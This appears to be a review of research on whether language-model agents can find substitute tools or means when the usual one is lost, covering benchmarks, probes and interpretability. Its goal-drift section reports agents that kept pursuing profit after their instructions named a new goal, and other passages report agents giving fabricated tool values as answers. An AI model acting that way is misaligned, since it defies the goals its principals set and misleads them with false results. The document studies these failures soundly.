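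*CostBench* (2025) gives agents composite tools and the smaller tools that each one combines, all with assigned costs. During a task, the benchmark can remove composite tools of a certain size, leaving the agent to carry out their steps separately. It can also change the costs while every tool still works. Comparing how an agent responds to the two changes could help a tester tell whether it switches only when it loses a tool or whenever another route becomes cheaper.

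### Swapping tools in the search results

In *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents trace records through a simulated retail business. Each of the 327 tasks takes at least five tool calls. In one, an accounting team has only the ID of a delivery attempt and needs to know which account paid for the purchase. One valid route takes eight calls, leading from the delivery attempt to the shipment, the order, the return request, the review of that return, the refund, the payment authorization, the payment intent (the record that starts a payment) and finally the account. The prompt outlines how such records are related, but the user doesn't mention any of the intermediate ones, so the agent has to work out its own subgoals.

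The library holds 1,665 tools, of which 185 work properly. Each working tool has five unreliable versions, whose descriptions disclose the problem, and three more that Liu and colleagues made for blocking. The agent can search for tools by the information it has, by the information it wants, or by both.

Before a run, the software chooses which tools to block, always leaving at least one route open. When a search would return a blocked tool, the software removes it from the results and puts something else there. If the blocked tool is `get_refund_status`, the agent may see any of these:

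- An *explicit failure* looks like the original but returns an error when the agent calls it.
- An *implicit failure* also looks like the original but returns nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna".
- A *semantically misleading* tool does something related but different, and its description says so. An example is `get_order_status`, which is a look-alike in our terms.

In the main test, all three appear in place of each blocked tool.

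Liu and colleagues block the same tools for every model. This makes the models easy to compare, but the blocks, like the random ones in Bench2Robust, can miss the route an agent was going to take. An agent that sees only a look-alike also gets no error showing that a tool is missing.

### Fewer routes and longer ones

With nothing blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.06 per cent of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.08, Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.19, GPT-5.4 51.90 and Llama 3.3 70B 18.96. The other five models, most of them small, each solved less than 4 per cent. GPT-5.4 fell to about 30 per cent when the software left only one route open, and to 11.36 per cent when that route was the longest one. The other three models in the blocking tests also did worse as routes closed, and worse still when only the longest remained.

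Part of this fall would happen even to an agent that replanned perfectly. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete a six-step route in 53 per cent of runs and a twelve-step route in only 28 per cent, even if it found both routes easily. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the shortest route got longer, even with nothing blocked. To isolate the difficulty of replacing a route, a tester could compare each blocked task with unblocked tasks whose shortest route is as long as the shortest one still open in the blocked task.

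Part of the fall in accuracy came from agents failing to notice that anything was wrong. When Liu and colleagues used one type of block at a time, implicit failures reduced accuracy the most in every model they tested. After an implicit failure in the mixed test, GPT-5.4 used the false value in a later call in 55.9 per cent of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 75.5 per cent. Agents never used an error message as a value in a later call, though they sometimes still searched for tools that needed the value they had failed to get.

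In one run, the tool that GPT-5.4 needed for the final step returned an error. The agent tried a tool with the same name plus "Core", received "aaabbbundefined", and gave that as the account number. Trying the second tool was reasonable because its description gave no sign of the fault. But the agent accepted the result and so missed its last chance to look for a real substitute.

Encouraging the agents to continue made little difference. When an agent gave a wrong answer, the software could send a message saying that the answer seemed incorrect and asking the agent to keep exploring. Even with up to five such messages per task, most models gained less than 5 points, so stopping too soon was not the main problem.

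The models also failed in different ways. With tools blocked, GPT-5.4 ended about 81 per cent of its failures, excluding format errors, by saying it couldn't determine the answer, although the prompt had promised that a solution existed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was still searching at the end of 85 per cent of its failures. Llama 3.3 70B ended 72 per cent of its failures with a wrong value, either made up or taken from a tool that didn't answer the question. Only Llama's behavior suggests that an agent may have accepted a different end, since the other two usually admitted they had no answer or kept looking for one.

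### Choosing by function or by resemblance

When the refund tool is missing, an agent that checks what a tool returns should reject `get_order_status` as a substitute. The two tools look alike because both take the same order ID and return a status, but an order's status may be "delivered" while its refund is still pending.

For each of four models, look-alikes made up at most 3 per cent of the blocking tools it called in the mixed test. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B never called a look-alike. Liu and colleagues conclude that current models can often use names and descriptions to reject tools that are only superficially related to what they need.

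This may be true, but the mixed test is weak evidence for it. Each look-alike appeared beside two near-perfect imitations of the lost tool, one that returned errors and one that returned nonsense. An agent that chose purely by resemblance would also have picked an imitation. The low figure rules out random choice among the three, which would have made look-alikes about a third of the calls. A fairer test would replace the blocked tool with only a look-alike. Liu and colleagues ran this condition too, and agents were more accurate in it than with implicit failures, but we can't tell from accuracy alone how often they called the look-alike.

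An agent could also reject `get_order_status` only because its name contains "order" and the request contains "refund". The benchmark makes word matching harder by using five to ten names for each kind of information, so a customer's name may appear as "name on the account". Even so, a model could match related words without considering what the tool does.

The unreliable versions of the working tools are a harder test. They take the same inputs and supposedly return the same output as a working tool, but their descriptions show, for example, that the data are out of date or only an estimate. With nothing blocked, GPT-5.4 tried to use a value from one of these tools in only 1.9 per cent of its calls, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 0.3 per cent. These figures are better evidence that the models consider what a tool actually provides, although they don't count unreliable values that went straight into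 an answer.

In one blocked run, Gemini 3.5 Flash worked around one bad tool result but accepted another. The agent asked for a payment intent ID and got −2147483648, which is plainly not a valid ID. It then achieved the same subgoal with a different tool, which found the correct ID by starting from the payment record instead of the authorization. Soon afterward, it gave this ID to an unreliable tool with "Preview" in its name and reported the wrong account number that the tool returned.

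Agents can also settle for a look-alike answer without calling a look-alike tool. A user asked Llama 3.3 70B for the authorization status of a payment. The agent traced the delivery to an order, found that the order's status was "refunded", made one unsuccessful search and answered "refunded". The correct answer was "approved". The agent had used a legitimate tool for order status, so counting misleading tool calls would miss this mistake.

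In another task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to find the payment method used for a particular purchase. It looked up the default payment method instead and reported that ID, which happened to be correct. The benchmark still marked the run as a failure, which seems fair, since the prompt includes a warning that similar-looking fields are not enough and people don't always pay with their default method. The shortcut violated the task's constraints, so it wasn't functionally equivalent to looking up the method for that purchase, even though it gave the right ID.

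### Searching backward from the result

To find the valid routes for each task, the benchmark's software works backward. It keeps a set G of the information it still needs. It picks an item in G, finds a tool t that returns it, and replaces the item with whatever inputs that tool requires:

G′ = (G \ out(t)) ∪ (in(t) \ D₀).

Here out(t) is what the tool returns, in(t) is what it requires, and D₀ is what the user has supplied. The symbol \ means "leaving out". In the accounting task, G starts as the account, then becomes the payment intent, then the authorization, and so on back to the delivery attempt. The user has supplied the delivery attempt, so G is then empty and the route is complete. If a tool is blocked, the software can look for another tool that returns the same item and keep the part of the plan already worked out.

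An agent can similarly search backward, looking for tools that return a particular item. The agents usually searched forward from information they already had. Llama 3.1 8B made 16.56 forward searches for every backward one, and Qwen3-14B made 14.18. Across the ten models, the relative frequency of backward searches correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.80).

This is weak evidence that backward search causes success. With only ten models, the standard formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but three are from the Qwen3 family, and two each are from the Llama, Gemini and GPT-5.4 families.

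General ability may also explain the correlation. Five of the models solved almost nothing, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between models that could do the tasks and models that couldn't, and the two groups probably differ in many ways. Accuracy correlated even more strongly with how many new kinds of information an agent's searches uncovered (r = 0.90). Success may also encourage backward search, because an agent that gets close to the account has more reason to look for a tool that returns it. A tester could learn more by switching off backward search in a single model and checking whether its accuracy falls, particularly when tools are blocked.

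Even if backward search helps, an agent can search for the final result just by copying a few words from the user's request. A search for an intermediate record that the user didn't mention, like the ticker symbol in the share-price task, would be better evidence of a subgoal.

Naming the goal in a search isn't enough either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, asked to find a payment intent ID, searched for tools that take one as *input*. All ten results required the ID it was trying to find.

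### Useful tools left unused

In PlanBench-XL runs with nothing blocked, 72.4 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures came after the agent made some progress, took a step that didn't help, and never made progress again. Liu and colleagues also checked which tools the agent had already found when it made an unhelpful call in a failed run. In 78.0 per cent of cases without blocking, and 71.1 per cent with it, these included a working tool that would have helped.

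In Hell or High Water, by contrast, the right function usually never appeared in the search results. The difference probably comes from the search tools. Hell or High Water returns at most nine functions that loosely match a description. PlanBench-XL returns every unblocked working tool that fits the inputs or outputs the agent asks for, so finding a tool is easier and more of the difficulty lies in choosing one.

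Agents tended to choose tools they had found recently. With blocking, 63.6 per cent of the unhelpful calls used tools from recent searches. When a useful tool was available, the agent had found it more than two searches earlier in 43.2 per cent of cases. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because in 53.4 per cent of cases a useful tool came up again after the agent had gone off course, and the agent often still didn't use it.

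An agent that planned backward would have a reason to remember a tool that returns the payment intent, because it would already be looking for the payment intent. An agent that only moves forward from its latest result might ignore the same tool until it had the right input. Planning only forward could explain the unused tools, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. Agents ignored useful tools about as often without blocking as with it, so they seem to have trouble following long routes in general, rather than replacing lost tools.

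A tester could check whether the agent has lost track of its tools or its goal by showing it a list of the tools it has already found, and what they return, before each call. The list should not repeat the user's request. If the agent then completes the longer route, it had only lost track of the tools.

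## Tests that require an unfamiliar replacement

Hell or High Water and PlanBench-XL test whether an agent can find and combine working tools that behave as described. To work out a share price from a portfolio tool, an agent must instead recognize that the tool can serve a purpose not given in its description. Researchers have studied this ability mostly with household objects described in words, and to some extent with computer programs.

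### Building tasks from a catalogue of uses

In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) test whether language models can find unusual uses for ordinary things. They first had GPT-5.2 build a catalogue of objects from eight household scenes, such as the kitchen and the garage. For each object, GPT-5.2 listed the parts, described each part's physical properties and current state, and wrote six things someone could do with it, which psychologists call *affordances*.

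The catalogue has 3,816 objects, 26,238 parts and 157,427 uses. Many are variants of the same object, since GPT-5.2 began with only about 50 objects per scene. Variants matter because an object's state can change its uses. For example, an empty vacuum cleaner bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion.

Each part has six uses, one normal and five improvised. GPT-5.2 graded the improvised uses from 1 (a last resort) to 5 (something most people would readily do). For example, the normal use of a lens in a pair of glasses is to bend light for the wearer. A grade 2 use is to cut tape or paper with the sharp edge of a broken lens. The entry lists the conditions for this use: someone has to break the lens first, and the material must be thin and softer than glass.

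To make a task, the software picks a use from the catalogue, and GPT-5.2 writes a request that calls for it without naming the object, the part or the action. GPT-5.2 then compares the chosen part with the object's other parts and with other objects in the scene. If another part of the same object would do the job better, the software picks a new use. If another object would do it better, the software leaves that object out of the scene. Finally, the software adds 3, 6, 9 or 12 distracting objects. There are 14,280 tasks.

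GPT-5.2 received a sample request to imitate, in which someone wants to treat only a small stain on a fabric jacket before washing it, but has no spray bottle or wet cloth. The hidden use is applying a little moisture to a surface, and the answer is apparently a sponge tip. Suppose the tip belongs to an envelope moistener, a small water bottle with a sponge at one end. A model taking the test has to pick the moistener from the objects in the room, name the sponge tip and not the bottle or the cap, and explain that pressing the tip against the stain will wet it.

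### The right object and the right part

Qian and colleagues tested ten models. On average, the models chose the right object in 51.5 per cent of tasks, but both the right object and the right part in only 19.1 per cent.

| | Right object | Right object and part | Right part when the object was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 17% | 47% |
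| GPT-5 Nano | 57% | 12% | 21% |
| Average of ten models | 51% | 19% | 37% |
| People, on 100 tasks | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| Random choice, roughly | 14% | 2% | 15% |

The last column and the last row are calculations from the published figures. They show that some of the drop from object to part is unavoidable, because an object has about seven parts on average. Once the models had the right object, they chose the right part more than twice as often as they would have by chance.

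The ten people in the study did slightly worse than the average model. They had to keep track of many parts and properties from written descriptions, whereas in a real room they could have picked up the moistener and seen that its tip was wet. So a low score doesn't show that someone is poor at improvising, much less that they have forgotten about the stain.

A model that chooses the right part may not understand why it works. When a model chose correctly, another language model rated its explanation from 1 to 5. Qwen3-32B chose the right part most often, but its explanations averaged 2.6 for overall correctness, compared with 3.9 for GPT-5.2. Qwen3-32B may sometimes have recognized a promising part without working out how to use it.

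The models did much worse when they had to request each object's description separately. On a sample of about 1,400 tasks, Qwen3-32B fell from 25 to 7 per cent and GPT-5.2 from 14 to 8 per cent. When GPT-5.2 got both the object and the part wrong, it had looked at the right object in only 8 per cent of cases. It often settled on an early idea without checking the other objects in the room.

### When only one answer counts

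Several unusual means may serve the same end, but CreativityBench accepts only one part of one object. Qian and colleagues chose this rule to make scoring clear. They filtered out better answers, but a slightly worse one may still work, for example by removing a stain.

The ratings suggest that the strongest models often chose a workable object that was marked wrong. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, the judge still rated its proposed action 4.3 out of 5 for feasibility on average, compared with 4.4 when it chose correctly. If these ratings are accurate, many of its "wrong" answers may have worked as well as the official one. The Qwen models' wrong choices were rated clearly less feasible than their right ones.

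The judge preferred the official answer in more than 95 per cent of errors, but it had been given the comparison from when the task was built, which already favored that answer. GPT-5.2 wrote the catalogue and the tasks, yet it recovered its own official answer only 18 per cent of the time. Some of these answers may be hard to find because they are somewhat arbitrary.

About one task in six requires a part's normal use, because the software draws answers in roughly equal numbers from normal uses and each of the five grades of improvised use.

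### Earlier tests with objects

In 2023, researchers had evidence that language models chose objects by association. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, asked children, adults and models how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve. The choices were a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The lid goes with coffee but doesn't help, while the plant pot can hold the cup and keep the heat away from the hand. They also asked which of the same objects went best with a mug sleeve, and the right answer was the lid.

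Across such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 per cent of the time and adults 96 per cent. Both groups also did well when asked which objects go together. The models, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, did nearly as well as people on that question but worse at choosing a useful object, and they again picked the lid for the hot cup.

The two questions have different goals but the same objects, so a participant who relies only on association will choose the lid both times. The models in this study are now very old. The newer models in CreativityBench chose the right object far more often than chance, which suggests that later models rely less on association, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

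*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,683 problems, of which 1,306 have a solution. About four in five of the solvable ones require using an object unconventionally, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle. GPT-4 drafted each problem by writing a simple version, adding a detail that ruled out the previous solution, and then adding distracting objects. The second step is close to disabling a preferred means. Testers could give an agent the problem before and after this step to check whether it would have used the solution that the detail ruled out.

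Human judges rated GPT-4's answers to the solvable problems as efficient in 18.9 per cent of cases and infeasible in 37.5 per cent. On a sample of 323 problems, including unsolvable ones, a randomly chosen human answer was correct 65.1 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did worse, largely because it failed to recognize when a problem had no solution. When a solution existed, GPT-4 was slightly more likely than the average person to find one that worked, though its solutions were often inefficient.

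Qian and colleagues later gave 100 of these problems to GPT-4.1-mini, a newer but small model. GPT-5.2 rated its solutions 3.44 out of 5 for feasibility. Telling the model to list each object's parts and properties before answering raised the rating only to 3.52. We can't tell from these ratings how far models have improved since GPT-4, because GPT-4 was scored on a different scale by a different judge.

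In both MacGyver and CreativityBench, a model only has to describe what it would do. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, executes each action. It contains 36 versions of escape-room games in which an agent can move, click on things, enter codes, apply one object to another, or combine two objects into a new one. Without hints, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 made only about 15 per cent progress on average.

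One puzzle involves a pestle, chalk, tape and a dirty mirror. The solution is to grind the chalk to powder with the pestle, blow it onto the mirror to reveal a fingerprint, and lift the print with the tape to open a safe. GPT-4o instead suggested drawing on the mirror with the chalk, cleaning it with the pestle and holding loose pieces together with the tape. It found a separate use for each object but did not combine them into a plan.

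Players in EscapeBench often have to discover the subgoals themselves, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o couldn't find an unfamiliar means to a known end. Someone who doesn't know that the safe needs a fingerprint has no reason to look for one on the mirror. Agents needed up to 40 per cent fewer hints when they were given a component that kept a list of unsolved tasks and another that suggested ways to use the available objects. The task list probably helped them find the end, and the suggestions probably helped them find the means.

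*AgentEscapeBench* (2026) moves the escape-room format to software. Agents call unfamiliar tools and combine their outputs, and fixed rules determine the score. This setup is closer to losing an ordinary software tool, but using an unfamiliar tool as intended is a different problem from using a familiar tool in a new way.

### Banning the last solution

*Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on programming problems, where solutions can be checked by running them, and bans techniques that a model has just used. This method is called *denial prompting*. It starts with 199 of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 solves a problem and then lists the techniques in its program, such as "for loop", "recursion" or "sorting". The software picks one of these at random, adds a ban on it to the problem and asks for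 another program. It repeats this up to five times, keeping the earlier bans.

In one problem, the program receives an even number of integers and has to pair them into points on a grid so that the shortest horizontal and vertical path through all the points is as short as possible. For 1, 2, 8 and 9, the minimum length is 2 units, which can be reached with the points (1, 8) and (2, 9). The simplest method is to sort the numbers, then use the smaller half as horizontal coordinates and the larger half as vertical ones.

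For this problem, the bans covered for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting and tuples, in that order. The bans on loops mostly affect how the programmer writes the method, because recursion, in which a function calls itself, can also repeat a step. The ban on sorting removes the main operation, but a program could still get the numbers in order from a heap, a data structure that makes it easy to take out the smallest number each time.

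Lu and colleagues measured a program's novelty by comparing it with 30 correct human solutions to the same problem:

novelty = |T \ H| / |T|.

T is the set of techniques in the model's program, H is the set of techniques found in at least one human program, and the bars mean the number of techniques in a set. If the model's program uses three techniques and recursion is the only one that no human program uses, its novelty is 1/3.

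They then gave each model the problems with different numbers of bans. GPT-4's results were as follows:

| Bans | Correct | Obeyed every ban | Correct and obeyed every ban | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 100% | 16% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 12% | 75% | 8% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 7% | 46% | 4% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 33% | 2% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 2% | 26% | 0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 2% | 14% | 0% | 15.3% |

Novelty rose as correctness fell, but this doesn't show that the models became more inventive. Average novelty includes programs that don't work. The human programmers were also free to use any technique, so a model that avoids a loop is likely to use something they didn't need. Recursion can therefore count as novel even though programming courses commonly teach it.

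The fall in correctness is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 solved only about 32 of the 199 problems without any bans. After one ban, the share of programs that were correct and obeyed the ban was half as large. It would be more useful to know how many of the original 32 problems GPT-4 could still solve. Programming models have improved greatly since this study, so its method is now more interesting than its scores.

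Denial prompting comes closer than the household tests to taking away a preferred means, because each ban covers a technique that GPT-4 had just used. Other models received the bans derived from GPT-4's programs, so we can be less sure that the bans covered techniques they preferred. The bans also don't disable the techniques. With five bans in force, 86 per cent of GPT-4's programs broke at least one, and we can't tell whether GPT-4 failed to find an alternative, misunderstood the ban or lost track of it.

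### When a software library is missing

A tester can make a tool unavailable by removing a software library, a collection of ready-made functions. Suppose an agent programming in Python has to make a photograph 400 pixels wide. It would probably use Pillow, an image library. If Pillow is missing, the agent might switch to another image library, which is a ready replacement, or write its own code to calculate the new pixels, which is a composed substitute. It could also display the photograph at that width in a web browser it controls and take a screenshot, a use of the browser that would be unfamiliar to most programmers.

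The tester has to block the agent from downloading another copy of Pillow, or the agent may reinstall it instead of finding a replacement. If the model saw a library function's code in training, rewriting that function is weak evidence that it can find an unfamiliar replacement. It may easily reproduce a well-known function from memory, and "write it yourself if the library is missing" may itself be a stored fallback. The browser is a better test because the agent has to recognize that a screenshot of a page can also produce a smaller photograph.

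### How much a success or failure tells us

Success with an unfamiliar replacement is better evidence against a stored fallback because an agent is less likely to have learned that fallback in advance. Here is an illustration with invented probabilities:

| Chance of success if the agent... | Familiar replacement | Unfamiliar replacement |
|---|---|---|
| relies on stored fallbacks | 80% | 10% |
| works back from the end | 90% | 50% |

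If the agent finds a familiar replacement, the odds that it works back from the end rise by a factor of only 90/80, or about 1.1. If it finds an unfamiliar one, they rise by a factor of 50/10, or 5. Failing to find the unfamiliar replacement is much less informative than finding it, because an agent that works back from the end can easily miss an unusual solution. That failure multiplies the odds by 50/90, or about 0.56, roughly the same as failing to find the familiar one (10/20, or 0.5).

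In CreativityBench, models did better on uses that were more common in the catalogue and on uses that people would more readily adopt. This fits the idea that models rely partly on uses they have seen before. But GPT-5.2 wrote the catalogue, so a use that is rare there may not be rare in the models' training text. Uses that people would adopt less readily also tend to be more awkward, so they may require more physical knowledge.

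An agent can pursue the right end and still fail because it lacks physical knowledge. Tian and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 proposing to lift an egg yolk with chopsticks. This would work if the yolk were firm enough, so GPT-4 seems to have understood what the user wanted but misjudged the yolk. The people who failed Duncker's box problem also knew the goal.

In CreativityBench, the most common reason for failure was a physical mistake, such as choosing a part whose shape or material didn't suit the job. The exact proportions are uncertain because the model that classified the failures read only a statement of why the official answer was better. Such mistakes are only weak evidence against the idea that the tested model represents the end separately from the means, because a plan that would work if the object had the properties the model ascribed to it is aimed at the right result.

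### A paired design

Most of these tests leave out the usual tool from the start. Nobody checks that the participant would have used it, although that is reasonable to assume when the tool is a mug sleeve. Tests that score a description may also give credit for a plausible plan that wouldn't work.

A paired design would give the same agent the same task with and without its preferred means, and score what it produces. For the photograph, the tester could first run each task several times with everything working, and keep the tasks in which the agent reliably uses Pillow and succeeds. The tester would then run those tasks in four conditions:

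| Pillow | What else the agent has | Successes in 100 tasks (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Another image library and a browser | 92 |
| Disabled | Another image library and a browser | 85 |
| Disabled | A browser | 34 |
| Disabled | A browser, with an instruction to use it for resizing | 68 |

The first condition needs fresh runs because some of the earlier successes will have been lucky. In every condition, the tester checks the finished file, accepts any permitted route, and records the agent's actions to see which route it took.

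In this example, the agent loses little when another library is available, but its successes drop to 34 when it has only the browser. In the last condition, where it knows to use the browser, it resizes 68 of the photographs. The difference between 68 and 34 therefore comes from failing to think of the browser or to choose it, and the difference between 92 and 68 comes from trouble carrying out the method. If the agent had also resized only 34 in the last condition, thinking of the browser would not be the problem.

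A similar test with household objects would need a simulator that calculates what happens when someone puts a hot cup in a plant pot, rather than one that allows only the uses its designers thought of. The tester should also ask the agent separately whether the cup will fit in the pot and whether the pot will keep the heat in. If the agent gets these facts wrong, its failure to choose the pot may have nothing to do with how it represents the end.

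Finally, the tester should change the user's goal, as in the share-price example with the auditor. Suppose a second user needs the resized photograph to keep the date and location stored in the original file. A screenshot doesn't preserve these, so it is no longer an adequate replacement unless the agent copies them across. If the agent gives both users a plain screenshot, it may have learned to make that substitution without checking whether it meets the user's goal.

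## Internal evidence that ends and means are represented separately

Researchers can also leave a means in place and remove its purpose to test whether an agent checks what the means is for.

### A key without a door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in small mazes drawn with text characters. The agent could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time toward a goal square. In one maze, it had to fetch a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way, and it reached the goal in all 100 runs.

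Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17.0 per cent of runs, and 75.0 per cent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

This experiment reverses the substitution test, in which the end remains but the usual means is gone. In the maze without a door, the agent's end is unchanged and the key is still there, but fetching the key no longer helps. An agent that fetches keys only to open doors should ignore it. The experiment also differs from devaluation in animals, where the food itself loses its value.

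The agent mostly ignored the key. Its pickup rate fell from 100 to 17 per cent, which suggests that its trips to the key depended largely on the door. The 75 per cent figure is less striking than it sounds, because it covers only the roughly 3 per cent of moves that weren't optimal. Detours toward the key were therefore only about 2 per cent of all moves. Almost any step in a grid takes the agent either closer to a given square or further from it, so random mistakes would head toward the key about half the time. Some pickups may also have been accidents, because the agent collects the key just by stepping on its square.

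Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected this key in 67.3 per cent of runs. This suggests that the key attracted the agent, but not that the agent failed to pursue the end, because the other route was no shorter. A preference for one side of the maze could explain part of the result. A tester could check this by counting how often the agent takes the same route when there is no key.

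Arghal and colleagues suspect that the attraction to the key comes from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The system prompt also explains the key's symbol, which may suggest that the key matters.

An agent like this could pass a substitution test for the wrong reason. If the usual key disappeared and a spare lay elsewhere in the maze, the agent would go to the spare because it is attracted to keys, whether or not there was a door to open.

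### Subgoals that outlast their purpose

Unlike the agent in the maze, which had no practice at fetching keys, the agents in *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), practiced a subgoal extensively before it lost its purpose. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with the end of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Its instructions were to maximize profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares.

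Arike and colleagues varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 rounds and then watched the agent for ten more. One of their two measures was

drift through inaction = H − H₀,

where H is the share of the final portfolio still in high-emission companies and H₀ is the same share in a run that never had a profit phase. If an agent ends with 30 per cent of its money in these companies, compared with 5 per cent in the other run, its score is 0.25. If the difference is negative, the score is 0. The other measure does much the same for new purchases.

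All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, and it kept only a few old shares after the hardest runs. In general, the agents were more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy more of them.

The agents could have been repeating their earlier behavior, or they could have adopted profit as their end. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the amount of text doesn't explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that the agents were repeating their earlier behavior, but an agent that produces random strings can't trade, and this is scored as drift even though the agent isn't pursuing profit.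 Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive. Some agents may also have missed the moment to change because they had to use a tool to check the fund's size.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They swapped the goals, so the agent cut emissions first and then had to maximize profit. Most models recognized when to switch, and most then drifted little. They did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run through the first phase and for ten rounds after it. Most still identified the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they didn't sell the old shares. After a 32-round first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten rounds.

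In these runs, the agents' statements and purchases followed the end, but the shares they kept reflected their earlier trading. This is some evidence that they represented the end separately from the earlier pattern of trading, although the end didn't control everything they did. An agent that does nothing also keeps its shares, so it isn't clear that these agents were still pursuing the old subgoal.

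Menon and colleagues also changed the end itself, having each agent pursue profit for 15 rounds and then rewriting its original system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that doesn't reason at length consistently kept pursuing profit, apparently because the record of their own earlier trades influenced them more than the written goal.

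### What probes found in the maze agent

Researchers can also examine an agent's activations to find out whether it represents its end. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the position of the goal, from these numbers.

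Arghal and colleagues trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before and just after it reasoned about a move in a maze. They trained one probe to label every square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, and others to estimate the distance to the goal and the agent's next moves. The mazes had no keys or doors, so the results don't explain the attraction to keys.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
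|---|---|---|
| Squares labelled correctly | 75% | 60% |
| Average error in distance to the goal | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |
| Next move predicted correctly | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The probe located the goal only roughly, though its top prediction was less than two steps away on average, even in mazes 15 squares wide. After reasoning, the next move was easier to decode and the layout of the maze was harder. Longer plans were also easier to decode before reasoning, when a probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. That baseline is too low, though, because an agent often walks in a straight line, so guessing the same move five times would beat it.

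If the agent acts on this rough map, the map should help predict its moves. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal according to the decoded map, and about 87 per cent were optimal in the actual maze, so the maze predicted the agent's behavior better. However, more than half of the moves that were mistakes in the actual maze were correct on the decoded map. We would expect this if the agent acts on the rough map, although some mistakes would fit the map by chance.

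Being able to decode the goal's position from the model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it to choose a move. The prompt contains that position, so the activations could encode it even if it doesn't affect the choice.

To test whether the model uses some information, researchers have to change that information. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run into another and see whether the output changes. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that each maze had a different best move. They copied activations from one maze's run into the other's, one layer at a time, for three layers. The agent's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts, but it always changed when they copied every layer at once.

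We learn little about the end from either result. Copying every layer for the tokens that describe the maze is nearly the same as showing the model a different maze. Copying every layer for the last token before the move may just transfer a decision already made. The failure of single-layer copying doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because other copies may remain in layers and tokens that the researchers left alone.

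### Replacing a planned rhyme

Researchers at Anthropic had more success at changing a subgoal inside a model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers separated the model's activations into *features*, patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

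When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In our terms, the end is a line that makes sense and rhymes, and "rabbit" is a subgoal. Suppressing the features disables that subgoal, and "habit" serves the same end because it also rhymes and fits the poem. The model also changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit the new ending.

This resembles replacing a ticker symbol with an ISIN, except that the model worked out the subgoal "rabbit" itself. Nobody told it to aim for that word, which did not appear in the prompt.

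The researchers also tested whether they could give the model a subgoal. Jacopin (2026) recounts in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that they injected features for chosen words in 25 poems, and that the chosen word appeared in the new line 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The 70 per cent measures how often they could force a new subgoal on the model. It doesn't measure how often the model replaces a subgoal it has lost, and the evidence for that comes mainly from the rabbit example.

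That example also has a simpler explanation. The features for "habit" were already active at the line break, along with those for "rabbit". Suppressing the stronger candidate may just have let the weaker one determine the rhyme, much as an agent with stored values for two routes takes route B when route A closes. Anthropic's description of the result, "a different planned rhyme", fits this explanation.

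Even so, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both "rabbit" and "habit", so the model had used part of its goal, the rhyme, to find its options. "Habit" therefore wasn't a stored fallback in the usual sense, though the model may not have gone back to the goal after losing "rabbit".

A tester could separate these explanations by suppressing every candidate active at the line break while leaving the rhyming sound alone. If the model then wrote a sensible line ending in a rhyme that had not been active before, such as "nab it", it must have used the sound to find another rhyme. Anthropic suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" in one test, but injected "green" at the same time, so the model did not have to find a third rhyme.

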